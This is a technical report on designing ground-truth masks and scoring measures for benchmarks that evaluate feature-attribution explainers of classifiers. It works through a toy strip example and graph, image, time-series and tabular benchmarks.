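# Designing ground truth for evaluating feature-attribution explanations in classification benchmarks

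## What an explanation benchmark contains and how it is scored

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by scoring the parts of its input. The models here are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, a molecule or a sentence, and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. It predicts the class with the highest score. An attribution is a list of scores, one for each part of the input, that measure how much each part contributed to the classifier's output. The parts may be pixels, atoms, time steps or words. An explainer is a method that produces attributions for a trained classifier. It explains the score of one class at a time, called the target class, which is usually the predicted class.

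Dozens of explainers exist, and they often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six explainers on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that found more than 400 measures for grading explainers. Many of these measures work without a known right answer, because ordinary data do not include one. A photograph with the label "bird" comes with no record of the pixels that led a particular network to that label. The builders of the benchmarks in this report choose or generate the data so that they know which parts determine the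 class, and they mark those parts.

A toy data set will serve as the example throughout. Each input is a strip of ten cells, and each cell is blank or holds an A or a B. The classifier's task is to tell strips that contain two neighbouring As from strips that do not. Here is one strip of the first class, with dots for blank cells:

`· B · A A · · B · ·`

The pair AA in cells 4 and 5 is the pattern, the part of the input that determines the class under the data set's rule. The two Bs are clutter. The mask is the benchmark's record of which parts of the input belong to the pattern, so for this strip it is a list of ten numbers, with ones at positions 4 and 5 and zeros elsewhere.

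### The four steps

*A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for graphs (networks of nodes and links, such as molecules) in four steps. Benchmarks for images and time series follow much the same order.

An explanation benchmark starts with data that have masks. For time series, the software package *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) adds a background signal, such as random noise, to a feature signal that is zero outside one time window. In the package's worked example, a series has 100 time steps, the window covers 30 of them at a random position, and the feature is a single pulse in one class and a burst of oscillation in the other. The package stores the window as the mask. For images, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) pairs rendered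 scenes of three to ten geometric objects with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The possible answers are the classes, and the mask consists of the sphere's pixels. Fontanesi and colleagues instead started with real molecules. Their program searches for a substructure that is much more common in one class than in the other, removes the molecules that don't fit this pattern, and marks the substructure's atoms in those that remain.

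Next comes training a classifier to high accuracy. The reason is simple enough: if the classifier cannot do the task, it has probably not learned the pattern, and the mask is then a poor guide to what drives its output. Every classifier that Fontanesi and colleagues went on to explain had an F1 score of at least 0.92 on validation data. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases that the classifier finds; 1 is perfect.)

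The researcher then runs the explainer on inputs that the classifier did not see in training, compares each input's scores with its mask, and averages the results. Fontanesi and colleagues did this for four explainers on 15 molecular tasks, with random scores as a control. Class activation mapping, an explainer that splits the network's final score into a contribution from each atom, came first on 13 of the 15 tasks.

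### Scoring an attribution against a mask

Suppose that an explainer returns these scores for the strip above:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | · | B | · | A | A | · | · | B | · | · |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The explainer has found both As but has also given a good deal of credit to a stray B.

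AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen marked part scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked part, with ties counted as half. Two marked and eight unmarked cells make 16 pairs. Cell 4 scores higher than all eight unmarked cells, and cell 5 scores higher than seven of them but lower than cell 8. AUROC is therefore 15/16, or 0.94.

The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes precision and recall at each rank, starting from the highest score. Precision is the share of cells ranked so far that are marked, and recall is the share of all marked cells found so far. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each marked cell. Cell 4 is first and marked, so precision there is 1. Cell 8 is second and unmarked, and cell 5 is third and marked, so precision at cell 5 is 2/3. The area is therefore the average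 of 1 and 2/3, or 0.83.

Relevance mass is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the mask. Here the total is 10 and the marked cells hold 7, so the relevance mass is 0.70. Arras and colleagues proposed this measure along with a stricter one, rank accuracy, which takes as many top-scoring parts as the mask has members and calculates the share of them that lie inside the mask. The top two cells are 4 and 8, and only one of them is in the mask, so rank accuracy is 0.50.

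One attribution has thus earned 0.94, 0.83, 0.70 and 0.50, and the gaps are not an accident of the example. AUROC compares marked parts with all the unmarked ones, most of which are easy. If the strip grew by 90 blank cells, each with score 0, the explainer's mistake over the stray B would be exactly as bad as before, yet AUROC would climb:

| Measure | Ten-cell strip | With 90 more blank cells | Ten cells, all with the same positive score |
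|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Relevance mass | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The last column shows the score of an uninformative attribution. This is one half for AUROC. For the precision-recall area and relevance mass, it equals the mask's share of the input, so those two scores are not directly comparable across data sets with masks of different sizes. Baer's software offers versions of AUROC and the precision-recall area that correct for mask size.

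An attribution with an AUROC well below 0.5 can still distinguish the marked features from the rest. On one of the molecular tasks of Fontanesi and colleagues, an explainer called Saliency, which scores each atom by the size of the output's gradient there, had an average AUROC of 0.018. Random scores would have given about 0.5. Saliency had ranked the marked atoms below almost all the others.

Many explainers return negative scores for parts that count against the target class, which complicates relevance mass. If the stray B had scored −3 instead of 3, the raw ratio would be 7/4, which can't be a share because it is greater than 1. Taking absolute values gives 0.70 again, and setting negative scores to zero gives 1. Arras and colleagues require positive scores for this reason. They tried ten ways of turning an image explainer's three colour-channel values into one positive number per pixel,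 and reported whichever did best for each explainer and measure. This favours the explainers, and part of a published score can come from the conversion.

None of these measures works when the mask is empty. AUROC cannot be computed without a marked part to draw, and relevance mass is zero whatever positive scores the explainer returns. This is partly why *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) has a separate category for null instances, inputs in which no part matters more than another.

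### Deletion effects and Shapley values

AUROC and its relatives grade an attribution but do not define what a part's contribution is. Two definitions recur in this literature.

The deletion effect of a part is the change in the classifier's output when someone removes or replaces that part. If f(x) is the output for the target class on input x, and x∖j is the same input with part j removed or replaced, the deletion effect is f(x) − f(x∖j).

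The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Start from an input with every part removed, put the parts back one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when part j arrives. The Shapley value of j is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S_R \cup \{j\}) - v(S_R)\right]$$

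Here d is the number of parts, R runs over the d! orders, S_R is the set of parts added before j in order R, and v(S) is the classifier's output when only the parts in S are present. This average includes the deletion effect, which is the change in output when j is added last.

In this example, the only parts are the two As of the strip. One classifier outputs 1 when both As are present, and another outputs 1 when at least one is present. Each outputs 0 otherwise.

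With the "both" classifier, removing either A drops the output from 1 to 0, so each A has a deletion effect of 1. The Shapley value averages an A's contribution over the two orders in which the As can be added. The first A added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each A has a Shapley value of 1/2. With the "at least one" classifier, removing one A leaves the other, so the output doesn't change and both deletion effects are 0. The first A added now contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so the Shapley values are again 1/2.

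| The classifier outputs 1 when | Deletion effects (left, right) | Shapley values (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| both As are present | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| at least one A is present | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Shapley values always add up to the total change in output, which is 1 here. Deletion effects need not, and they add up to 2 in the first row and 0 in the second. However, deletion effects distinguish the two classifiers, which work quite differently but have identical Shapley values. The second row also shows a problem with scoring against a mask. An explainer that reports deletion effects correctly would return zero for every cell and get an AUROC of 0.5, the same as for a constant, even though this classifier responds only to the marked cells.

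Both quantities depend on what "removed" means. Sarpong and Commey's running example is the "both" classifier, written as the product x₁·x₂. The credit splits evenly when measured from a reference input in which both parts are absent, but all of it goes to the second part if the first is already present in the reference. They regard both results as valid because each comes from a different comparison. Computing the exact Shapley value requires the classifier's output on every subset of parts, which means 1,024 subsets for the ten-cell strip and is generally infeasible beyond about 20 parts. Explainers that target Shapley values on images or long texts therefore usually estimate them from a sample of subsets or work with larger parts.

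### What a mark can mean

A builder who marks cells 4 and 5 might mean any of three things:

- The mark is data-true if the part predicts the class in the data.
- It is model-true if this particular classifier used the part.
- It is convincing if a person who sees the explanation finds it persuasive.

The contrast between data and model goes back to Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), who showed in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* how much the two can differ. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using US health-survey records on 25,535 people. The model never received body mass index (BMI). They then computed Shapley values in two ways. The first breaks the statistical links between known and missing features and gives BMI exactly zero. The second uses those links to fill in missing features and gives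 BMI some credit, because BMI is correlated with features the model uses. That credit is wrong as a description of the model but reasonable as a description of which features carry information about mortality.

Chen and colleagues found that the better version depended on the task. For loan applicants who want to lower a bank model's estimate of their risk, changing the features ranked highest by the model-true version worked much better than changing those ranked highest by the data-true version. In a simulated drug study, the data-true version found more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined the response to the drug.

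*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other, and the essay suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Fontanesi and colleagues use "plausibility" differently, for AUROC against the mask, which involves no human judge.

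Most such benchmarks record the data-true answer, and their builders hope that it is also model-true. The builder knows the rule that produced the labels, so the mask is data-true by construction. The builder does not know which features the trained network uses, and usually infers from its accuracy that it uses the marked ones. For example, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places six kinds of geometric shape on backgrounds drawn from the same distribution for every class, so the background cannot help the model classify. It then "reasonably assume[s]" that the model's decision regions match the mask. Baer describes this assumption as common, and notes that it fails if the generating process leaves a shortcut, a feature that predicts the class in the data but is not the marked pattern. The strip example has such a shortcut, because if both classes have the same clutter, strips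 with AA hold two more As on average, and a classifier could do fairly well by counting As.

The argument is strong when the builder has removed every other clue, but it is still an inference about the classifier, not an observation of it. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) states that comparing an explanation with the mask is incorrect when the trained model does not rely on the marked subgraph. In that case, a faithful explainer would lose points for showing what the classifier did.

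Some builders try to avoid assuming that an accurate classifier uses the intended features. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues remove each part of the input in turn and use the effect on the trained classifier's output as the right answer. The classifier therefore doesn't need high accuracy, and one of theirs had an F1 score of only 0.63. The method needs inputs whose parts can be removed cleanly. The bird images they use have separable beaks, wings and tails, and the training data include birds with missing parts, so the classifier has already seen birds without wings. The method also has the limitation shown in the table above, where two parts both get zero if either is enough on its own.

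Another option is to replace the trained network with a model whose rule is known. In one experiment in *ShapBPT* (2026), the "classifier" is a formula that returns the share of the mask's pixels still visible, so it follows the mask exactly. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network carries out a known rule. These rules include the Boolean AND and OR, which correspond to the "both" and "at least one" classifiers. Data-true and model-true then coincide, but the models are less realistic. The ShapBPT formula has no layers, so explainers that read a network's internal activations cannot run on it.

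### The three schemes on the strip

So far the strip has had one pattern and one rule. Benchmarks differ in how they assign patterns to classes and in which classes they mark. The literature contains three main arrangements.

In a per-class scheme, every class has its own pattern and its own masks. In the strip example, each strip contains either AA or BB, but never both, depending on its class, and the benchmark marks whichever pair is present. The pulse and the oscillation in Baer's example follow this design. With only two classes, though, a classifier can succeed by detecting only AA and assigning every other strip to the BB class.

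In a deciding-pattern scheme, the presence, strength or number of one pattern determines the class. The strip at the start of this section fits this scheme if the classes are "contains AA" and "does not contain AA". In a version based on number, every strip would have between one and five As. Strips with three or more would belong to the class "many" and the rest to "few", and every A would be marked in both classes.

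In a partial-coverage scheme, some classes have masks and others have none. The presence version of the AA rule naturally produces such a scheme, because a strip without AA has nothing to mark. A builder could also produce one under the AA-against-BB rule by recording masks only for the AA strips.

| Rule | Strip | Class | Marked cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA against BB | `· B · A A · · B · ·` | AA | 4, 5 |
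| AA against BB | `· · A · · · B B · ·` | BB | 7, 8; none if the builder marks only AA |
| AA present or absent | `· B · A A · · B · ·` | present | 4, 5 |
| AA present or absent | `· B · · A · · B · ·` | absent | none |
| Three or more As | `A · A · · B A · · ·` | many | 1, 3, 7 |
| Three or more As | `· · A · · B · · · ·` | few | 3 |

"Per-class" and "deciding-pattern" describe the class rule, which is how the data set assigns a class to an input. "Partial coverage" instead describes which classes get masks. A data set can therefore be both deciding-pattern and partial-coverage, as in the "AA present or absent" rows.

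The molecular benchmarks of Fontanesi and colleagues show the overlap. Five of their 15 tasks use a different substructure for each class and mark both. The other ten use a single substructure that occurs in only one class and give every molecule in the other class an empty mask. In one of those ten, 987 molecules have marked atoms and 1,195 have none, so the AUROC reported for that task is computed only from the smaller class.

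## A separate pattern for each class

A per-class scheme gives every class its own pattern, and every input contains exactly one of those patterns. If the classes are numbered 1 to C and their patterns are P₁ to P_C, the class rule is

$$y(x) = c \iff x \text{ contains } P_c \text{ and no other } P_k$$

An input with two patterns, or with none, has no class under this rule, so the builder leaves it out. Every remaining input has a non-empty mask, so AUROC and the other measures work in all classes. But because exactly one pattern is always present, a classifier that recognises all but one of the patterns can infer the last one from the absence of the others.

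### Planting the patterns

A widely used example for graphs is BA-2Motifs, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) built to test a new explainer in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*. "BA" stands for Barabási–Albert, a way of growing a random graph in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many links. Half of the graphs have a "house" attached to the random part, which is a square of four nodes with a fifth node as the roof. The other half have a ring of five nodes, and the attached shape determines the class. The data set has 1,000 graphs of 25 nodes each. Luo and colleagues marked links instead of nodes: the links inside the shape are the mask, and an explainer should score them above the rest. (A house has one more link than a ring, so the average number of links per node is a shortcut.)

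HouseColors, which Fontanesi and colleagues list among the usual synthetic data sets, has a house in both classes, green in one and blue in the other. Unless the background also has green and blue nodes, a classifier can ignore the shape and still be right every time, even though the mask covers the whole house.

For time series, the pulse-or-oscillation example in Baer's package adds one of the two features to background noise with a standard deviation of 1. The pulse has a height of 3, and the oscillation has an amplitude of 3 and repeats every 10 steps. The window's position is random, so no single time step is tied to either class. The example also rescales the series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If it does this after adding the feature, a pulse lowers the rest of the series because it is always positive, while an oscillation doesn't shift the mean because it completes three full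 cycles in its window. The unmarked steps would then carry some information about the class.

### Finding the patterns in real molecules

OpenGraphXAI, a suite of 15 molecular tasks by Fontanesi and colleagues, starts from molecules that already have class labels, so its program has to find patterns that fit those labels. The program uses Weisfeiler–Leman colouring, a fast procedure for comparing graphs, because searching for every possible substructure in every molecule would take far too long.

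The colouring starts by giving every atom a colour for its element. In each round, every atom gets a new colour based on its neighbours' colours in the previous round. For example, a carbon between two other carbons and a carbon between a carbon and an oxygen start with the same colour but have different colours after one round. After two rounds, an atom's colour also reflects its neighbours' neighbours, and after ℓ rounds it summarises everything within ℓ links. Each colour then stands for a kind of neighbourhood with radius ℓ, so the program only has to look for that colour to check whether a molecule contains the neighbourhood.

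This choice also suits the classifiers, which are message-passing networks. Each layer updates every atom's internal state from the states of its neighbours. A network with L layers cannot distinguish two molecules that have the same colours after L rounds, but a sufficiently expressive one can distinguish those that differ. The network can therefore, in principle, learn a pattern defined by a colour. But colours are coarser than substructures. Every atom in a ring of three identical atoms has two neighbours just like itself, as does every atom in a ring of six, so all nine atoms have the same colour after any number of rounds. Fontanesi and colleagues warn that their patterns need not be fragments a chemist would recognise.

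The program then applies one of two policies. The two-colour policy produces a per-class scheme:

1. For each colour, count the molecules of each class that contain it.
2. Shortlist the K colours with the largest surplus in class 0 and the K colours with the largest surplus in class 1.
3. For each pair of colours c₀ and c₁ from the two shortlists, keep the class-0 molecules that contain c₀ but not c₁, and the class-1 molecules that contain c₁ but not c₀. Discard all others.
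4. In each molecule that remains, mark every atom with its class's colour, along with all atoms within that colour's radius.

The two-colour policy produced the five tasks that mark both classes. Fontanesi and colleagues call these tasks alfa, bravo, charlie, delta and echo. The one-colour policy, which requires a single colour that occurs in only one class, produced the remaining ten.

The filter in the third step removes about three quarters of the molecules. Alfa, bravo and charlie come from NCI1, a collection of compounds screened for activity against lung cancer. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2026), who use the same collection in *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, count 4,110 molecules in it. The filter keeps between 1,006 and 1,124 of them in each of the three tasks. It ensures that the marked pattern predicts the class perfectly for these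 molecules, but something else, such as a small fragment of the pattern, might predict it just as well.

A large suite makes it easier to tell whether one explainer is really better than another. Fontanesi and colleagues ranked four explainers and a random control on each task, then used the Friedman test, which checks whether the rankings agree across tasks more than expected by chance. They needed at least seven benchmarks to reach p < 0.01, and all 15 gave p of about 10⁻⁸. In a follow-up test, only class activation mapping (CAM) ranked significantly above the control. CAM had an advantage here because these networks add up the final states of all atoms and apply one linear layer to the total, so the class score splits exactly into one term per atom. Only five tasks mark both classes, fewer than the seven needed, so a comparison restricted to them would probably need some of the more than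 2,000 further benchmarks that the program can generate.

### Switching the target class

With masks in every class, a benchmark can show whether an explainer finds the pattern in all classes or only in some. It can also test whether an explanation depends on the target class. This takes an input that contains both patterns, such as this strip from the AA-against-BB version of the toy data:

`· A A · · · B B · ·`

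The explanation should pick out cells 2 and 3 when the target class is AA, and cells 7 and 8 when it is BB. Suppose the classifier's score for each class is 1 when that class's pattern is present and 0 otherwise. Removing an A then lowers the AA score by 1 and leaves the BB score unchanged. Deletion effects give an AUROC of 1 for both targets, as long as each comparison uses the target's own mask.

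A poor explainer might give every letter a score of 1 and every blank a score of 0, without using the classifier. It would get a perfect AUROC on a strip with AA and no clutter. On the strip above, the two marked cells score higher than the six blanks and tie with the other pair, so AUROC is (12 + 2)/16, or 0.875, for either target. Its relevance mass falls to 0.5. The explanation also stays exactly the same when the target changes, which is more direct evidence that the explainer is poor.

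When there are only two classes and the outputs are probabilities, the two probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The deletion effects for BB are then those for AA with the signs reversed, and the same holds for Shapley values. An explainer that returns absolute values will produce the same list for both targets and fail the test, even if it has measured every effect correctly. The test therefore needs signed attributions or separate raw scores for the classes.

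The main weakness is that the training data contains no strips like this one, so two networks can give the same output on every training input but respond quite differently to the strip. A failed test may therefore be due to a bad explainer or to a classifier that behaves oddly on an unfamiliar input.

### The one-detector problem

The unfamiliar strip matters because ordinary accuracy cannot show how many patterns the classifier has learned. Let a be 1 if a strip contains AA and 0 if it does not, and define b in the same way for BB. In the data, a + b is always 1. The following three formulas for the AA score therefore agree on every strip in the data set:

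$$f_1 = a \qquad f_2 = 1-b \qquad f_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+a-b)$$

One classifier looks only for AA, another only for BB, and a third for both. If the BB score is 1 − f, all three are right every time.

Consider the first classifier on a strip that contains BB. It gives BB a score of 1 because it has found no AA. Removing a B changes nothing, since there is still no AA in the strip, and every deletion effect is zero. The Shapley values are zero as well, because a completely blank strip already gets a BB score of 1. With all ten cells tied, AUROC is 0.5. A perfect attribution thus gets the following scores:

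| Classifier | AUROC on AA strips | AUROC on BB strips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| looks only for AA | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| looks only for BB | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| looks for both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who sees only the average would conclude that the explainer is mediocre, even though it has described a one-detector classifier without error. With C classes, a classifier can use C − 1 detectors and treat the remaining class as the default. The average for a perfect attribution is then 1 − 1/(2C), which is 0.875 for four classes and 0.95 for ten. Adding classes raises the average, but the default class still scores 0.5.

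The strip with both patterns does expose the first classifier. With BB as the target, each A has a deletion effect of −1 and each B has an effect of 0. The marked Bs therefore score higher than the two As but the same as the six blanks, so the AUROC is 0.625 instead of 1.

### Signs of one-detector classifiers in OpenGraphXAI

Fontanesi and colleagues report scores for each class separately, so we can look for this pattern in their results. They do not discuss the one-detector problem, so what follows is an inference from their tables.

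| Task | Pattern radius (class 0, class 1) | Network layers | F1 on test data | CAM's AUROC (class 0, class 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alfa | 3, 3 | 3 | 0.983 | 0.942, 0.642 |
| bravo | 3, 1 | 4 | 0.991 | 0.697, 0.988 |
| charlie | 0, 3 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.883, 0.599 |
| delta | 3, 3 | 4 | 0.973 | 0.900, 0.898 |
| echo | 3, 2 | 4 | 0.919 | 0.856, 0.706 |

On alfa and bravo, CAM is close to perfect in one class and much weaker in the other, which is what we would expect if the network had mostly learned one pattern. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation, because alfa's test set has about 110 molecules and the standard deviations of the scores (0.068 and 0.144) are too small to produce a gap of 0.30 by chance. Delta shows no such gap, so its network may well have learned both patterns.

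Results from other explainers partly support this. On alfa, integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, scored 0.921 in class 0 and 0.616 in class 1. GNNExplainer, which learns which atoms the network needs to keep its prediction, scored 0.673 and 0.450. Since these two and CAM are quite different explainers but all do worse in class 1, the cause is more likely to lie in the classifier or the mask than in the explainers. On bravo, however, GNNExplainer and CAM do better in class 1, while integrated gradients does slightly better in class 0.

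Another possible explanation is that the masks include atoms the network doesn't need. A pattern with a radius of 3 includes every atom within three links of its centre, but the network may need only a few of them to recognise the pattern. The explainer then loses points for leaving out the others. This could explain the result on bravo, where the class with the smaller pattern has the higher score. It fits alfa less well, where both patterns have a radius of 3, and it doesn't fit echo, where the class with the larger pattern has the higher score.

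Charlie provides the best evidence. Its class-0 pattern has a radius of 0, so it is a single atom of a particular element. Its class-1 pattern has a radius of 3. The selected network has only one layer, so each atom's state reflects only that atom and its immediate neighbours, and the network cannot detect the whole class-1 pattern. Yet it reached an F1 of 1.000 on the training, validation and test data. The simplest explanation is that it detects the class-0 element and predicts class 1 when that element is absent. It might instead rely on some small fragment that is common in class 1, which the tables cannot rule out.

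Integrated gradients scored 1.000 on charlie's class 0, with a standard deviation of zero, and 0.406 on class 1. These scores are close to what a correct explanation of a one-detector network would get. Fontanesi and colleagues name integrated gradients as the best explainer on charlie, but CAM scored higher on class 1 and had a higher average over the two classes (0.741 against 0.703).

### Making the classifier learn both patterns

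The most direct remedy is to add the missing combinations to the data. BA-Neg, a data set by Lu and colleagues, has four classes of 300 graphs each: graphs with a house, a five-node ring, both shapes, or neither. A classifier that detects only houses cannot tell "house" from "both" or "ring" from "neither", so it can be right at most half the time. The network that Lu and colleagues trained classified every graph correctly, so it did not rely on houses alone. Because the training data includes graphs with both shapes, a researcher can also switch the target class on these graphs without leaving the training distribution.

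Even so, perfect accuracy does not prove that the network recognises the shapes. The published graphs have 35 to 45 nodes and 34 to 47 links, as one would expect if the random backgrounds were trees (graphs without loops). A tree has one link fewer than it has nodes. Attaching a ring raises the number of links minus the number of nodes by one, and attaching a house raises it by two. This difference would then be −1 for "neither", 0 for "ring", 1 for "house" and 2 for "both", and a network could identify all four classes by counting nodes and links.

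The extra classes also mean that a complete explanation would have to include what a graph lacks. A graph now belongs to the class "house" because it has a house and lacks a ring, but a mask can show only the house. Lu and colleagues found signs that their network used such absences. They reconstructed its output from logical rules about which substructures a graph contains. When they barred rules that mention a missing substructure, the agreement between the reconstructed and actual class probabilities fell from 92.3% to 71.6%. The "neither" graphs have no pattern to mark, so BA-Neg lacks one advantage of the per-class scheme, a mask for every class.

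Another remedy is to include damaged patterns. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) removes one link from the attached shape in a third of the BA-2Motifs graphs and gives those graphs a class of their own. A classifier that recognises a house by one corner will now confuse some intact houses with damaged ones. The builder should never remove the link between a house's walls and its roof, because that leaves a ring of five nodes, which is the pattern of a different class. A ring that loses a link becomes a chain, and since the random background is full of chains, such a graph is in effect a "neither" graph.

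Villia and colleagues used this data set, BA-2Motifs-3classes, to test counterfactual explainers, which search for a small change to the input that switches the predicted class. One of their controls tries adding and removing links until the prediction changes. A single change was enough on both the original data and the three-class version. In the original, 60% of these changes touched the attached shape, compared with only 24% in the three-class version. The network trained with damaged shapes may have depended less on the shape, which is the opposite of what a benchmark builder would want. The drop could also occur with a network that recognises rings perfectly, because a new link in the background can create a ring of five nodes there, and the network should respond to it. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

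### Shapes in fixed places

The schemes so far assume that a pattern can turn up anywhere. When each class's pattern has a fixed place, its absence has a place too, and it becomes harder to say what the mask should include. XAI-TRIS, a set of image benchmarks, has this problem. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) describe its construction in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*. Each image in their version has 8 × 8 pixels and combines random noise with shapes made of four pixels, a T and an L. There are four tasks:

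- In the linear task, the program adds either a T or an L to the noise, always in the same place.
- In the multiplicative task, the places are also fixed, but the shape multiplies the noise instead of adding to it. The marked pixels then have the same average in both classes and differ only in how much they vary, so a linear classifier cannot use them.
- In the moved-and-rotated task, the T or L can appear anywhere and at any angle.
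- In the exclusive-or task, every image contains both shapes. In one class the program adds both or subtracts both, and in the other it adds one and subtracts the other.

In the linear task, an empty T place is evidence for an L. If the two places do not overlap and the noise is independent across pixels, the best linear classifier puts equal positive weights on the four T pixels, equal negative weights on the four L pixels, and zero on the other 56. An explainer that outputs the size of these weights ranks all eight pixels equally, whichever shape is present.

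If an explanation gives equal top scores to the eight pixels where the two shapes can appear, its precision depends on the mask. Clark and colleagues measure precision as the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that fall in the mask, where k is the size of the mask. If the mask contains only the shape that is present, k is 4 and the top four are an arbitrary choice from the eight tied pixels, so the expected precision is 0.5. If the mask contains both places, k is 8 and precision is 1. Clark and colleagues define the ground truth as the signal pattern added to each image, which, read literally, is only the shape that is present. They also refer to "features forming the tetrominoes" (a tetromino is a shape made of four squares), which would fit a mask of both places. For this classifier, the larger mask is the right one. In the moved-and-rotated task, the larger mask can't be defined, because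 a missing shape has no particular place.

The exclusive-or task removes the one-detector problem completely. The T is added in half of the images of each class and subtracted in the other half, so a classifier that uses only the T does no better than chance. The same is true of the L. Both shapes therefore belong in the mask for both classes, so the mask doesn't distinguish the classes, and switching the target cannot move the explanation from one shape to the other. Only the combination of signs is specific to each class.

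XAI-TRIS also has versions with smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other. In these versions, a classifier can improve its predictions by using pixels outside the mask. Clark and colleagues illustrate this with two features. The first contains the class signal plus noise, and the second contains only noise that is correlated with the noise in the first. If both noises have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the best linear classifier computes x₁ − 0.8x₂. The second feature carries no information about the class on its own, but subtracting 0.8 times its value reduces the noise variance to 0.36. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. An explainer that faithfully reports the classifier's weights gives the suppressor 80% as much importance as the first feature, and all of that importance is counted as error when the explanation is scored against the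 mask.

Average precision across 16 explainers and all four tasks was lower on the smoothed backgrounds than on the unsmoothed ones. Clark and colleagues then tried five ways of removing the correlations from the data before training, and three of them recovered most of the lost precision. That result is consistent with the classifiers having used suppressors, in which case a flaw in the mask caused part of the drop.

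### When classes share features

A binary mask also fails when all classes depend on the same features to different degrees. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, handles this with graded masks for tables of numbers. Each row has 20 features and belongs to one of three classes. In the linear task, only the first five features matter. Each class c has its own weight W_cj for each feature j, and the class with the highest weighted sum, after some added noise, becomes the label. The right answer for class c is each feature's share of the total:

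$$t_j(x,c)=\frac{|W_{cj}(x_j-\bar{x}_j)|}{\sum_{l=1}^{5}|W_{cl}(x_l-\bar{x}_l)|}$$

Here x̄_j is the average of feature j. Suppose only two features matter, both are one unit above their averages, and the weights are (2, 0.5) for class A and (0.5, 2) for class B. The shares are then 0.8 and 0.2 for class A, and 0.2 and 0.8 for class B. Because each row has a different right answer for each target class, a researcher can test an explanation method by switching the target class on an ordinary row, without constructing an input unlike the classifier's training data. Katakam did not run this test and explained only the predicted class, on rows that the network had classified correctly.

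The comparison measured rank correlation with the true shares, the overlap between the top k features in each list, and the share of credit given to irrelevant features. On the linear task, Katakam's own explainer, which filters the network's gradients through their typical directions in the training data, had the highest rank correlation, 0.707, and gave 6.6% of its credit to irrelevant features. Multiplying each input by its unfiltered gradient gave a rank correlation of 0.521 and put 29.9% of the credit on irrelevant features.

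The overlap measure is hard to interpret on the sparse nonlinear task, where k is 5 but each class's score depends on only two or three features. All the other features have a true share of exactly zero, so the rest of the "true" top five is an arbitrary choice among ties. An explainer that ranked the relevant features first and the others at random would match only about 50% to 65% of the list, depending on the class. The best explainers reached 51%, which is much closer to that ceiling than to 100%.

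A deeper problem with the formula is that the labels do not determine the weights. Subtracting the same amount from a feature's weight in every class lowers all the class sums equally, so the same class still wins. If the first weight falls by 1 in the example above, class A's weights become (1, 0.5) and class B's become (−0.5, 2). Every label stays the same, but the right answer for class A changes from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.67 and 0.33. A network cannot recover the builder's weights from the labels, so an explainer can lose points for describing the trained network correctly. Using each weight's difference from that feature's average weight over all classes would remove the ambiguity, because a change common to all classes cancels out.

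## One pattern that decides the class

In a deciding-pattern scheme, the classes do not have patterns of their own. The builder chooses a quantity q that measures how much of the pattern an input x contains, such as the number of copies or the length, and a threshold t. The class rule is

$$y(x) = 1 \iff q(x) \ge t$$

Inputs with y = 1 form the positive class and the rest form the negative class. If q counts copies of the pattern and the threshold t is 1, a negative input has no copies to mark. If t is 5, it can have up to four, and the builder has to decide whether to mark them.

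### Five kinds of rule

The simplest rule is presence, where q counts copies and t is 1. In BA2grid the pattern is a 3 × 3 grid of nodes. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, generated 1,000 random Barabási–Albert graphs and attached a grid to half of them. A grid adds nine nodes, so they made the backgrounds in that half nine nodes smaller to keep graph size from revealing the class. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* describes the Benzene data set, which has 12,000 molecules labelled by whether they contain a benzene ring, a ring of six carbon atoms.

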